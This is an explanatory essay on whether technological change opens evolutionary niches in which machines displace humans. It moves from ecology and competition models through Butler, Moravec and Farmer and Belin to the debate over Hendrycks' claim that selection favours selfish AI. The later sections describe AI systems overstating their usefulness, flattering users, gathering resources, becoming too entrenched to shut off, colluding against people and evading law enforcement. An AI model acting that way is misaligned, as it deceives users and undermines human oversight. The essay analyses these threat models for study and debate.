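# Does technological change create evolutionary niches that displace humans, or the artificial successors of humans?

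## Niches, competition and what displacement means

According to an old argument, each technological advance opens new ways of making a living, and the agents best suited to them need not be the people who made the advance. Machines that adapt faster than people, or can do more, would then take over the position people hold now, and later machines would replace those machines for the same reason. Whether the argument is right depends partly on questions biologists have studied for a century: when one population drives out another, when two coexist, and how organisms alter the environment they compete in.

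About 15,000 years ago, some hunter-gatherers in the Levant began to stay in one place for long periods. *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) traces the house mouse's life alongside humans to those settlements. In Archaeology's *Mice May Have Lived With Humans Long Before Farming*, Weissbrod explained that a wild mouse came back and displaced the house mouse when people briefly returned to a mobile life. By the time farming began, house mice made up 80 percent of the mice. *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal* reports that only the largest and longest-lived settlements of this early period had house mice, while smaller sites had only the native species. People had unintentionally created a niche for the house mouse, which displaced another mouse rather than people.

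### The niche

A niche is the set of conditions and resources with which a kind of organism or agent can maintain itself. *Concluding Remarks*, by the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1957), gave the best-known formal definition. A species can survive and reproduce only within a range of values for each feature of its environment, such as temperature or saltiness. If two features act independently, plotting their limits on a graph gives a rectangle. Adding a third feature gives a box, and including every relevant feature gives a volume in a space of many dimensions, which Hutchinson called the fundamental niche, a term he credited to the ecologist Robert MacArthur. The realised niche is the part that a species still holds when a competitor is present.

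Two freshwater shrimps of the British Isles show the difference. Where *Gammarus pulex* and *Gammarus deubeni* can both live, *pulex*, which has two or three times the reproductive potential, appears to win. But *deubeni* tolerates more salt and has a refuge in brackish water. It has lost part of its fundamental niche and survives in the rest. (The case has a loose end, which Hutchinson admitted: *deubeni* is also missing from some favourable places where no competitor lives.)

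A refuge of this kind exists only if part of the weaker species' niche lies outside the stronger one's. A species whose niche lies wholly inside another's survives only where it is the better competitor. A machine that could use everything humans live on, and more, would put humans in that position.

### Competitive exclusion

Competitive exclusion occurs when one population eliminates another by using the same limiting resources more effectively. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist G. F. Gause reported producing it in test tubes. He grew two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled creatures that eat bacteria, on a daily ration of food. When grown alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. *P. aurelia* also multiplied faster, with a growth coefficient of 1.12 per day against 0.79. When Gause put them together, both grew until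 about the fifth day, and by then they were together using all the food. *P. aurelia* then gained at the expense of *P. caudatum*, which eventually disappeared.

*P. caudatum* fared differently against another competitor. Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* recounts how it persisted alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which ate yeast and left it the bacteria. The medium could matter too. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* could multiply faster than *P. aurelia* but was less resistant to accumulated waste. Neither species is the better competitor in general, since *P. caudatum* has the advantage when rapid use of the food decides the contest and *P. aurelia* has it when resistance to waste does.

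It is less certain how far the principle applies outside the laboratory. Hutchinson thought it fundamental but conceded that competition is extremely hard to identify in nature. The philosopher Justus (2019) is more doubtful about the niche concept itself, and points out that Gause's own explanation made little use of it and relied mainly on a pair of equations.

### A worked example

The mathematician Vito Volterra analysed competition of this kind in 1926, and the equations now carry his name and that of Alfred Lotka. For two species they read:

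dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − (N1 + a12 N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − (N2 + a21 N1)/K2)

N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations, and dN1/dt is the rate at which N1 changes. r1 is the growth rate per individual of species 1 when room is plentiful. K1 is its carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment supports when species 2 is absent. The overlap coefficient a12 is how much of species 1's room one individual of species 2 takes up, relative to one individual of species 1. It is 0 if the two species live on entirely different things and close to 1 if they use the same things in much the same way. It can exceed 1 when individuals of species 2 eat a great deal or foul the surroundings. The symbols r2, K2 and a21 have the same meanings with the species swapped. The large bracket is the share of room still free, and when it falls below zero the population shrinks.

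Suppose K1 is 100, K2 is 150, and both overlap coefficients are 0.9. When species 2 has filled the environment, its 150 individuals take up the equivalent of 0.9 × 150 = 135 places for species 1, which has only 100. Species 1's bracket is then 1 − 1.35 = −0.35, so its few remaining individuals dwindle. A full population of species 1 takes up only 90 of species 2's 150 places, so species 2 can always increase from small numbers, and species 1 dies out.

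If both coefficients fall to 0.5, a full population of species 2 takes up only 75 of species 1's 100 places, so species 1 can still grow. Species 2 can likewise grow when species 1 is at its full 100. The two populations stop changing when both brackets equal zero, which means N1 + 0.5 N2 = 100 and N2 + 0.5 N1 = 150. The solution is about 33 of species 1 and 133 of species 2.

Species 2 has the same larger carrying capacity in both cases, so a superior competitor need not eliminate an inferior one if their needs differ enough. Their needs must differ more when the gap in carrying capacity is larger. Species 1 survives here only if the overlap, a12, is less than K1/K2, or two thirds. If species 2 could reach 1,500 instead of 150, a12 would have to be below one fifteenth.

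The growth rates do not affect either result. Each r multiplies its whole bracket, so doubling r1 changes how quickly the populations reach their resting point but not the resting point itself. Growing faster and being more capable are therefore separate advantages, although arguments about machines often treat them as the same.

Growth rate does matter once something keeps removing individuals. Abreu, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition*, used a version of the equations in which both species suffer the same additional death rate. These deaths lower the population that each species could sustain alone, and lower it more for the slower grower. In the earlier case with overlaps of 0.9, if species 1 grows at a rate of 2 per day and species 2 at 1, a loss rate of 0.6 per day cuts their effective carrying capacities to 70 and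 60. Species 1 then takes up 0.9 × 70 = 63 of species 2's places, more than the 60 available, so species 2 now dies out.

Abreu and colleagues tested the prediction on five species of soil bacteria, which they grew in all ten possible pairs and diluted every day. At the mildest dilution, tenfold, the slower grower excluded the faster one in seven pairs and coexisted with it in the other three. Heavier dilution favored the fast growers. *Pseudomonas veronii*, the slowest, eliminated *Enterobacter aerogenes* at tenfold dilution but lost to it at ten-thousandfold, though *P. veronii* could have survived that dilution on its own. One pair could end in either coexistence or exclusion at the same dilution, which the simple model does not allow.

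The same point changes the reading of Gause's most famous result, which is treated as a textbook case of superior efficiency. Gause removed a tenth of each culture daily to count it. He estimated that 64 units of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 105 of *P. aurelia*, which makes the two species almost exactly level in the equations once the food is fully in use. As Gause recognised, *P. aurelia* won mainly because it grew back faster after each removal.

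### Three senses of displacement

Displacement is the loss of a position to a competitor, and the word covers three different outcomes.

Extinction is the plainest outcome. *P. caudatum* went extinct in Gause's tubes but not in the wild, so a claim of extinction must also specify where it happened. A population may instead survive in reduced numbers, as species 1 does when its rival arrives and reduces it from 100 to 33. It may also survive without dominance. Suppose species 1 lives alone at its carrying capacity of 100, and a newcomer arrives with a carrying capacity of 10,000 and no niche overlap. Once the newcomer reaches that capacity, species 1 still has 100 members but makes up less than one percent of the individuals present.

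For humans, dominance includes both relative numbers and control over land, energy and the decisions that shape the future. The competition equations have no variable for control. People could in principle remain as numerous and as well fed as today while other agents made all the important decisions, or they could decline in number and keep control. Evidence for one kind of displacement is therefore weak evidence for another, and a forecast that machines will "replace" humans is not very informative unless the kind of displacement is specified.

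### Lewontin's conditions

In the worked example the competitors never change, because every r, K and a is a constant. Real populations evolve, and the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions for this: individuals must differ from one another, those differences must be associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. A population will evolve while these conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection, and offers reformulations of his own.

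Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, the faster strain will outnumber the slower by about a thousand to one after ten hours, though neither has deprived the other of anything. Selection therefore does not require scarcity, although scarcity intensifies it.

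His other example involves nothing alive. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, in a mixture of its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, some of which were copied faster. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without that substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

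Lewontin's three conditions don't require genes or cells, and he stated that inheritance could be cultural, so some writers apply them to AI systems. But a population can meet the conditions without its fastest copier taking over. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle called *red* multiplies faster than the normal kind inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Selection among whole moulds counters the mutant's advantage inside them, and the two kinds of particle persist together.

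### Niche construction

Organisms also change their environment and so change which traits selection favours, a process called niche construction. The biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term, and he, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed the theory in a 2003 book. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) gives two tests for it: an organism must significantly modify its surroundings, and the modification must alter the selection pressures on its own population or another. A third test, whether the affected population evolved in response, separates niche construction from evolution by niche construction. Dairy farming passes all three, because it created the conditions in which gene variants that let adults digest milk spread through human populations.

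An organism that changes its environment can alter selection on other species as well as on itself. Laland and colleagues give the example of a nest, which creates selection for defending and maintaining it, and also for other animals to move in or leave their eggs there. These effects can outlast the builder, as when a beaver's dam and lake persist after the beavers that made them are gone.

Builders can also spoil their own niche. In Gause's experiments with yeast, alcohol from the cells killed their young buds and stopped the population growing while there was still sugar left. A change in the environment can also alter competition between species, because it changes the coefficients that the worked example treats as constants. When Gause let some oxygen in to his two yeast species, one species' growth coefficient rose more than fourfold and the other's by about a third. The first species'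 overlap coefficient, which measures its effect on its rival, fell from about 3 to 1.25.

Nobody disputes that niche construction happens, but its place in evolutionary theory is controversial. *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray's (2004) review of the 2003 book, describes the book's proposal to reformulate evolutionary theory so that niche construction ranks second only to natural selection. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014), one advocate and a team of sceptics, examined that claim. The question of displacement needs only the undisputed part, that builders change the conditions of competition for themselves and others.

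Humans do this mostly through technology. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* treats human niches as thoroughly technological. It describes a disruptive technology as one that upsets people's settled ways of relating to their surroundings, so that those affected must adapt with whatever resources they have. One of its examples is Amazon, which began as a small online bookshop at an apparent disadvantage. It eventually changed the book trade to suit its own methods better than those of the established shops, many of which closed.

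## The argument that tools make room for their makers' replacements

People ran both Amazon and the bookshops that it put out of business, so in that case some people displaced others. For humans as a whole to lose their place, the technology itself has to become the competitor. Writers have argued since the 1860s that it will, and most versions of the argument rely on these premises:

1. Technology changes the conditions in which people live, and so opens new niches.
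2. Machines can occupy some of these niches. Their designs vary and pass from one model to the next, and the designs that do well spread.
3. Machines adapt faster than people, or will eventually be able to do more.
4. Machines come to compete with people for things that people depend on, such as land, energy, income and control over decisions.
5. Machines stop needing people to maintain and reproduce them.
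6. Nobody prevents any of this, either by restricting what people may build or by limiting the competition.

If all six hold, machines displace people.

It takes more premises to show that machines could eliminate humans through competition than to show that they could end human dominance. House mice live in a niche that people created, but they depend on the food people store, so they could hardly drive people to extinction and survive. To eliminate humans through competition, machines would have to compete with them for essentials and be able to survive without them. Humans could lose their dominance without that competition, because machines that used nothing people need could still come to outnumber them.

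### Machines under human care

The English writer Samuel Butler read *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. In 1863 he applied its theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch. He compared the simple lever with the machinery of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and judged that machines had advanced far faster than animals or plants. His account is a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which machines to copy and usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Butler's example was the watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct.

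Samuel Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected people to survive this and even to live better than before, because the machines would need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. He wrote that if every animal in Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be at least as badly off without people.

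Butler saw that this protection might not last, because it held only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he thought people had every interest in bringing that about. Even while machines need people, that need protects people less than he supposed. A farmer who needs sheep has a reason to keep a flock, but much less reason to spare any particular sheep. Butler also claimed that meat-eating had added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away, which is hard to believe of modern industrial farming.

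The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, which he may not have meant seriously. He added that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. His point bears on the premise that nobody intervenes, because dependence on technology makes it harder to restrict. People who rely on machines for food and transport can't simply switch them off.

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace how Butler's view changed. In 1865 he treated machines as extensions of the human body that improved people's powers and changed the environment in which people evolved. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that machines were living as parasites on their designers and that people who relied on them would degenerate. His views all rest on the observation that machines develop with human help, which doesn't show who gains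 in the long run.

Not every early writer assumed that people would do the selecting. In about 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a learning machine that might make others like itself. As Taylor and Dorin recount, the copies would differ slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would tend to last longest. Marshall's machines meet Lewontin's conditions without a breeder. This is an ecosystem scenario, in which open competition determines which machines multiply.

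In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots rise up and surround the factory, but they cannot make more of themselves without a secret written formula, which is the humans' only bargaining chip. According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, Čapek was the only one of the early authors it covers to engage seriously with human control over robot reproduction. Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal thought people could probably keep control only if they stopped developing technology altogether.

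### Replacement by one's own product

A century after Butler, the Glasgow chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith proposed that something similar had happened at the origin of life. It is hard to explain how molecules as elaborate as RNA and DNA could have formed before evolution began. He suggested that the first replicators were clay crystals. A crystal grows from a solution and breaks, and each piece grows again. If the flaws in its structure pass to the pieces, and some flaws help a crystal grow or stay in place, clay can evolve by natural selection.

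Some clays might then have begun to make organic molecules that helped them grow. The essay *Genetic Takeover* explains how such a product could replace its producer. At first the new substance is useful but not essential, so it can vary without killing the organism that makes it. It then begins to pass from parent to offspring and to carry information of its own. It takes over the old material's tasks roughly one at a time, until the organism can do without the old material. Nothing has to translate the old information into the new medium, because the new medium evolves in conditions that the old organism supplies. Genetic takeover is this replacement of one carrier of inherited information by another that first arose as its product.

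The evidence that clay did any of this is poor. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of comments on the theory, quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who rejected the theory because nobody had convincingly shown heredity in clay. The physicist Paul Davies also found very little experimental support, though he thought the principle of takeover was sound. His assessment seems fair. The theory describes a coherent way for a product to replace its maker gradually, with each step useful at the time, but it gives no reason to think such replacements are common.

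The roboticist Hans Moravec thought another genetic takeover had begun. In September 1987, he and Cairns-Smith spoke at a conference on artificial life in Los Alamos. Yaeger (1987) recorded in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos* that Moravec expected computers to reach human-level intelligence in 20 to 50 years, depending on whether they were supercomputers or desktop machines. Moravec's talk was published as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989).

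In Moravec's version, genes are the clay and culture is the organic molecule. Genes built brains, which produced a body of information now stored outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. In *Mind Children* (1988), he accepted that culture still depended completely on biological humans. But he argued that machines were doing more to maintain it each year, and that the takeover would be complete when they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves.

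Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, described how machines might get from one position to the other. The robots of the time were expensive and about as clever as insects, so they had only a few profitable niches, such as welding and painting cars. Those uses encouraged research, which would lead to more versatile robots with more uses. He expected robots with the general competence of a human between 2030 and 2040. His account adds an economic reason for a small niche to grow into a large one, which Butler's letter lacked.

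The comparison with clay is weaker on resistance, because people, unlike crystals, can notice that their product is replacing them. Moravec himself wrote that humans had acquired partial sight and could help guide evolution. In his account, DNA loses its position while culture continues in machines, which he regarded as humanity's descendants. Humans would still lose their place to artificial successors, but someone who cares mainly about the survival of human knowledge might consider this a success.

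### Machines that no longer need people

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) gave a more general reason to expect competitors. They suggested in *Artificial Life* that whenever a medium can hold a large amount of specific information, patterns emerge that spread by taking over the medium's resources. Computer networks were such a medium, and computer viruses were already spreading in them. In 1988, one virus halted computing at many major American universities and laboratories.

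Farmer and Belin were careful not to overstate the evidence. Computer viruses copied themselves and used their host's energy, but small changes usually broke them, and they evolved mainly through human programmers. In a simulation called VENUS, programs competed for space in a computer's memory, and simple self-copying programs emerged without anyone writing them, but they never became very complex. Farmer and Belin said the central problem in the field was probably how to make self-copying patterns robust enough to keep evolving. Their general principle therefore had good support for the claim that self-copiers appear, but almost none for the claim that they go on to outgrow their hosts.

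Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to become independent of people in stages. At first humans would alter the organisms' designs for commercial purposes, much as they already revised the blueprints of cars, and both sides would benefit. As the organisms became more intelligent, they could take control of their own designs. Economic and political pressure would drive the process. Farmer and Belin worried most about military use, because people might be unable to dismantle self-reproducing weapons even if everyone later agreed to.

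One of their examples, considered by a study group sponsored by NASA, is self-reproducing machines that would mine aluminium on the moon, starting from 100 tonnes of equipment. Machines need neither air nor water and can run on sunlight, so they do well where people cannot live. Machines that stayed on the moon would take almost nothing that people use, but this would do little to protect people if the machines later began using the Earth's resources too.

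Farmer and Belin thought that artificial life would probably emerge within 50 to 100 years and that it might compete with humans. They didn't think succession would necessarily be bad. Humans would shape the first artificial organisms and their drives, and the results could be anything from a disaster to humanity's finest creation.

### Why prosperity is weak evidence of safety

So far, technology has helped increase the human population and raise living standards. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, and billions of people have escaped poverty. These gains seem to suggest that technology favours humans.

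A 2026 reply, called the "Darwinian honeymoon", is that a group about to lose its place would probably prosper first. Growth depends on the agents that already exist, and the easiest way to get more out of them is to give them what they want. They therefore prosper as the whole system grows, until some other arrangement produces more growth without satisfying them. *Memetic Takeover*, an earlier essay on cultural evolution, contains a similar idea. It describes memes (units of culture that people copy) as spreading faster by rewarding the humans who help spread them.

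Chickens are the main example. Their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, may have numbered in the tens of millions. After domestication, people fed chickens and protected them from predators, and by 1700 there were perhaps a billion, though both figures are rough. Disease made crowding impractical, so most of the birds ranged freely by day. Farmers had to give chickens something like their natural life to keep them.

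Later inventions removed those constraints. Antibiotics and vaccines made dense flocks possible, and vitamin D in the feed replaced sunlight. Mechanised processing made farms with millions of birds practical. Breeders produced chickens that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, often with hearts and legs that cannot support their bodies. A chicken could not have predicted this from the previous few thousand years, and the earlier prosperity of chickens had contributed to the growth that made factory farming possible.

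The honeymoon idea weakens past progress as a reason for optimism, but it isn't a reason for pessimism. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose someone starts out thinking that humans are equally likely to keep their place or lose it, and that two centuries of progress would happen 90 percent of the time if humans were going to keep their place and 45 percent of the time if they were going to lose it. Observing the progress then raises the probability of keeping it from 50 to 67 percent. If the honeymoon idea is right and progress is nearly as likely before a loss, say 85 percent, the probability rises only to 51 percent.

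The argument's proponent doesn't predict that humans will share the fate of chickens or that AI will outcompete humans, who are far more powerful than chickens ever were. The pattern requires cumulative growth, in which the dominant group's success produces the means of its replacement. Growing human power is better evidence for this pattern than growing human welfare, because farming may have made most people's lives worse at first but increased the power of those at the top. Ordinary competition between species doesn't fit the pattern, since a declining species is presumably easier to replace than a thriving one.

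The chicken example is also limited because chickens were not displaced in any of the three senses. They never held a dominant position, and they are now more numerous than ever. They lost their welfare, and people could lose theirs in the same way without any fall in numbers. The mechanism is the part of the comparison that is useful for the question of displacement, since chickens had some protection until new technology gave farmers an alternative to treating them fairly well.

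### How fast a population can adapt

Speed matters in all these versions of the argument. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) described the history of life as a series of faster and faster ways to adapt. Genes change through the birth and death of bodies. Learning doesn't require a new body for each experiment, and foresight can rule out a bad action before anyone takes it. Language and culture then pass on the results. He wrote that technical society was rediscovering in years techniques that biological evolution had taken millions of years to find.

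In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore named the human version of this advantage the cognitive niche, and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in 2010. Plants evolve poisons and animals evolve ways to escape, but each defence takes many generations. A person can work out how to cook the poison away or set a trap, and can change the method within days if it fails. People win these contests because their prey can respond only by evolving. A machine that could reason and revise its methods much faster than people might gain the same kind of advantage over them.

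Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that this account overstates the importance of individual intelligence. Nobody is clever enough to invent everything needed to live in the Arctic, for example. The men of Sir John Franklin's 1840s expedition died there despite their equipment and experience, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The Inuit had inherited clothing, tools and hunting methods that many people had improved over generations, often without knowing exactly why they worked. On this view, humans occupy a cultural niche, and their main advantage is learning from one another.

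The two accounts suggest different dangers. If the human advantage is individual reasoning, a machine that reasoned better could overcome it. If the advantage is accumulated culture, the machine would also need access to that culture and a way to add to it. But a machine that could learn from the written record would gain much of this advantage without repeating the history that produced it.

For genes, simple algebra gives a limit on speed. Suppose the best value of some trait, such as body size, moves by an amount k each generation, and the population's average follows at a distance L. Selection moves the average towards the best value by G × γ × L per generation. G is the amount of heritable variation in the trait, and γ (gamma) measures how sharply fitness falls with distance from the best value. If the environment changes at a steady rate, L grows until the population moves as fast as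 its target:

G γ L = k, so L = k / (G γ)

Trailing behind has a cost, which lowers the population's growth rate by γL²/2 per generation. Let r be the growth rate of a population that is exactly on target. The population can persist only if r is at least γL²/2, so L can be no greater than √(2r/γ). Substituting this into the first equation gives the fastest change that the population can follow:

k = G √(2 r γ) per generation

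The geneticists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published a limit of this form in 1993. Reinhard Bürger and Lynch later studied finite populations, in which chance fluctuations lower the safe rate.

For a trait measured in standard deviations (a unit of its normal spread in the population), with G = 0.4, γ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the limit is 0.4 × √0.01 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. A population could then follow a change of one standard deviation every 25 generations, which is 625 years if a generation lasts 25 years and 750 if it lasts 30. If a machine lineage had the same values and a generation of three months, it could follow the same change in a little over six years, so its limit per year would be 100 to 120 times higher.

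That ratio depends on assuming that r is the same per generation. If the two populations instead have the same growth rate per year, the one with longer generations grows more per generation and can withstand a larger loss of fitness. The machines' advantage then falls to the square root of 100 to 120, or about 10 or 11. Heritable variation matters more than growth in either case, because doubling G doubles the limit, while doubling r raises it by only 41 percent.

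A population that exceeds the limit goes extinct, so the formula doesn't apply directly to loss of dominance. It also describes people poorly. Human surroundings have changed enormously since 1800, far too quickly for genetic change to account for much of the adaptation, yet the human population grew throughout.

### Adapting through culture

People mostly adapt through culture. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* reports Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood's argument that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster. A person inherits genes once, from two parents, but can keep learning from anyone. Genetic changes have often followed cultural ones, as they did after dairy farming began, and *In the Light of Evolution* (2010) adds the example of extra copies of a gene for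 digesting starch.

This reply works well against any argument that compares machines with human genes, but less well against Moravec. He thought of machines as part of culture, and the knowledge that helps people adapt also helps them build better machines. Farmer and Belin added that cultural change without biological change has limits, because the human brain can absorb only so much of what culture produces. People therefore turn to tools that store information, and then to tools that process it for them. If so, adapting through culture is one of the ways people open niches for machines.

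Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, thought that modern life had already changed too fast for human biology to keep up. He said that many people manage anyway because humans are flexible, but that some never do.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, put numbers on the acceleration that Farmer and Belin had expected. In their model each individual takes one of two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds in any generation. Those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the fraction f that takes the first action equals the probability p that it succeeds. Any other fraction costs it this much growth per generation:

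p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their main example p jumps from 0.40 to 0.60, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Under Darwinian evolution nobody's inherited behaviour changes, so the population adapts only as that rare lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, the others also close a tenth of their remaining gap each generation. Agent-directed evolution adds a search. Before learning, the agent produces one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best. Lo and Zhao simulated how many generations each process takes to reduce the lost growth:

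| Share of the loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the delay in Darwinian adaptation comes at the start, while the adapted lineage is still rare. Learning removes that delay because the other individuals can improve without waiting for their replacements to multiply. Ten variants are faster than one, but they cut the time by less than half because no single variant can close more than half of the gap.

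The ranking doesn't always hold. In this example, learning must close more than about 8 percent of the gap per generation to beat selection in the long run. The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator knows which is best. When Lo and Zhao gave the evaluator a wrong target, the agent approached the wrong behaviour, and more search only got it there sooner. An agent can therefore adapt quickly and still do worse than a slower competitor. Selection could still correct the population, but slowly if the error was small. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.60, their formula gives the correctly adapted lineage an advantage of about 0.005 per generation, compared with 0.081 at the start of the main example. A lineage that began as one individual in 10,000 would need roughly 1,800 generations to catch up.

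Lo and Zhao count generations, so the comparison between machines and people depends heavily on what counts as a generation. If humans adapt only through genes, with a generation of 25 years, the 145 generations in the table take about 3,600 years. A machine lineage that searches and learns every three months needs 6.2 generations, or about 19 months. But people can also copy better methods within their lifetimes. If they close a tenth of the gap every year, they need 22 years. If they also try several methods and keep the best, as scientists and firms do, with one such round a year, they would need about six years. Machines would then adapt about four times as fast as people, rather than more than 2,000 times as fast. Their advantage could grow again if they shortened their rounds to days, or if people struggled to absorb changes every year.

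### The premises that need evidence

Technology opens niches, and engineers can change a machine's design faster than evolution can change human genes. The other premises are much less certain. One is that AI systems can undergo natural selection that humans do not direct, as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued they will. Another is that faster adaptation would bring lasting success. But in the competition equations, a higher growth rate changes the outcome only when something keeps removing individuals, and in Lo and Zhao's model, fast adaptation towards the wrong target leads to failure.

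It is also unsettled how closely the needs of machines and people would overlap, which could decide whether people die out, become fewer or only lose their dominance. Nor is it settled whether machines would ever manage without human help. Butler expected machines to be kind to people for as long as they needed that help, and a companion paper by Lo and Zhao models when selection favours machines that benefit people, and whether such behaviour lasts. Finally, the argument depends on people being unable or unwilling to restrict machines that threatened their position. People would have the most reason to restrict those machines once they depended on them, but they would also lose the most by doing so then.

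## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution, and that selection will then favour systems that act against human interests. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers were still debating this in 2026.

### Selection for selfishness

The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so many different systems will exist at once. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers copy code, adjust existing models, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance, even though nothing reproduces biologically. People also use and copy some systems more than others. He compares this with web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome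 and Microsoft moved to a browser based on the same technology.

In his account, competition between companies and between countries drives the selection. For example, a company lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) produce its advertising. When months of human checks find nothing wrong, the company drops them. Later it gives the agent a bank account and authority over other systems, and rivals that refuse to do the same fall behind. Competition also favors less restricted agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it usually performs better and other companies copy it.

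Hendrycks calls the resulting traits selfish, meaning that they help a system's information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. An AI could spread by seeming more useful than it is, telling users what they want to hear, or acquiring resources. A company could also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do too much damage.

This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, and a word processor that put typists out of work would count as selfish for the same reason. Evidence that AI spreads at some people's expense is therefore not evidence that it will seek power or resist control.

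His historical evidence has a similar gap, because it shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance, but not that the systems became more selfish. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, and their developers understood them less well.

### Why animal altruism might not extend to people

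Natural selection has also produced animals that help one another, so Hendrycks considers whether the same causes could protect humans. One is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another that may later return the favour. It works only while both sides have something to offer, and he expects people to have little to offer far more capable AIs.

Another cause is kinship. According to a standard rule in biology, selection favours helping a relative when

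r × b > c

Here r measures how closely the helper and the recipient are related, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the loss to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours helping only if the benefit is more than twice the loss. Between an AI and a person r is roughly zero, so no realistic benefit would be enough. Copies of the same AI would be much more closely related, so selection could favour AIs that helped one another against people.

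Groups of cooperators can also outcompete other groups, but a group of only AIs would do better than one that included humans unless the humans contributed something. Hendrycks says moral reasoning might lead a wiser AI to treat people well, but only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. He thinks it would be foolish to rely on all three.

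These arguments show that people can't count on the usual causes of altruism in animals. But people can still influence machines by deciding which ones to build and copy. Hendrycks discusses this as a countermeasure but doubts it would be enough by itself. His critics think it changes what selection would favour in the first place.

### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

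They explain the difference with Darwinian spaces, a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. It treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how accurately individuals copy their traits, whether small changes in design tend to have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they don't mutate, although some copy themselves more than others.

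Animals inherit traits mainly from their parents, whereas an AI company can adopt a rival's idea immediately. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. However, bacteria also share genes across lineages, and they evolve quickly. Sharing can speed up adaptation, even though it makes a family tree harder to draw. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI systems that could incorporate useful code with bacteria that pick up antibiotic resistance from unrelated strains.

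A more important difference is that engineers can often predict what a change will do, so they can make large changes deliberately. They can also choose among the results. Boudry and Friederich think this choice matters more, because people could select for the traits they wanted even if all the variation were random.

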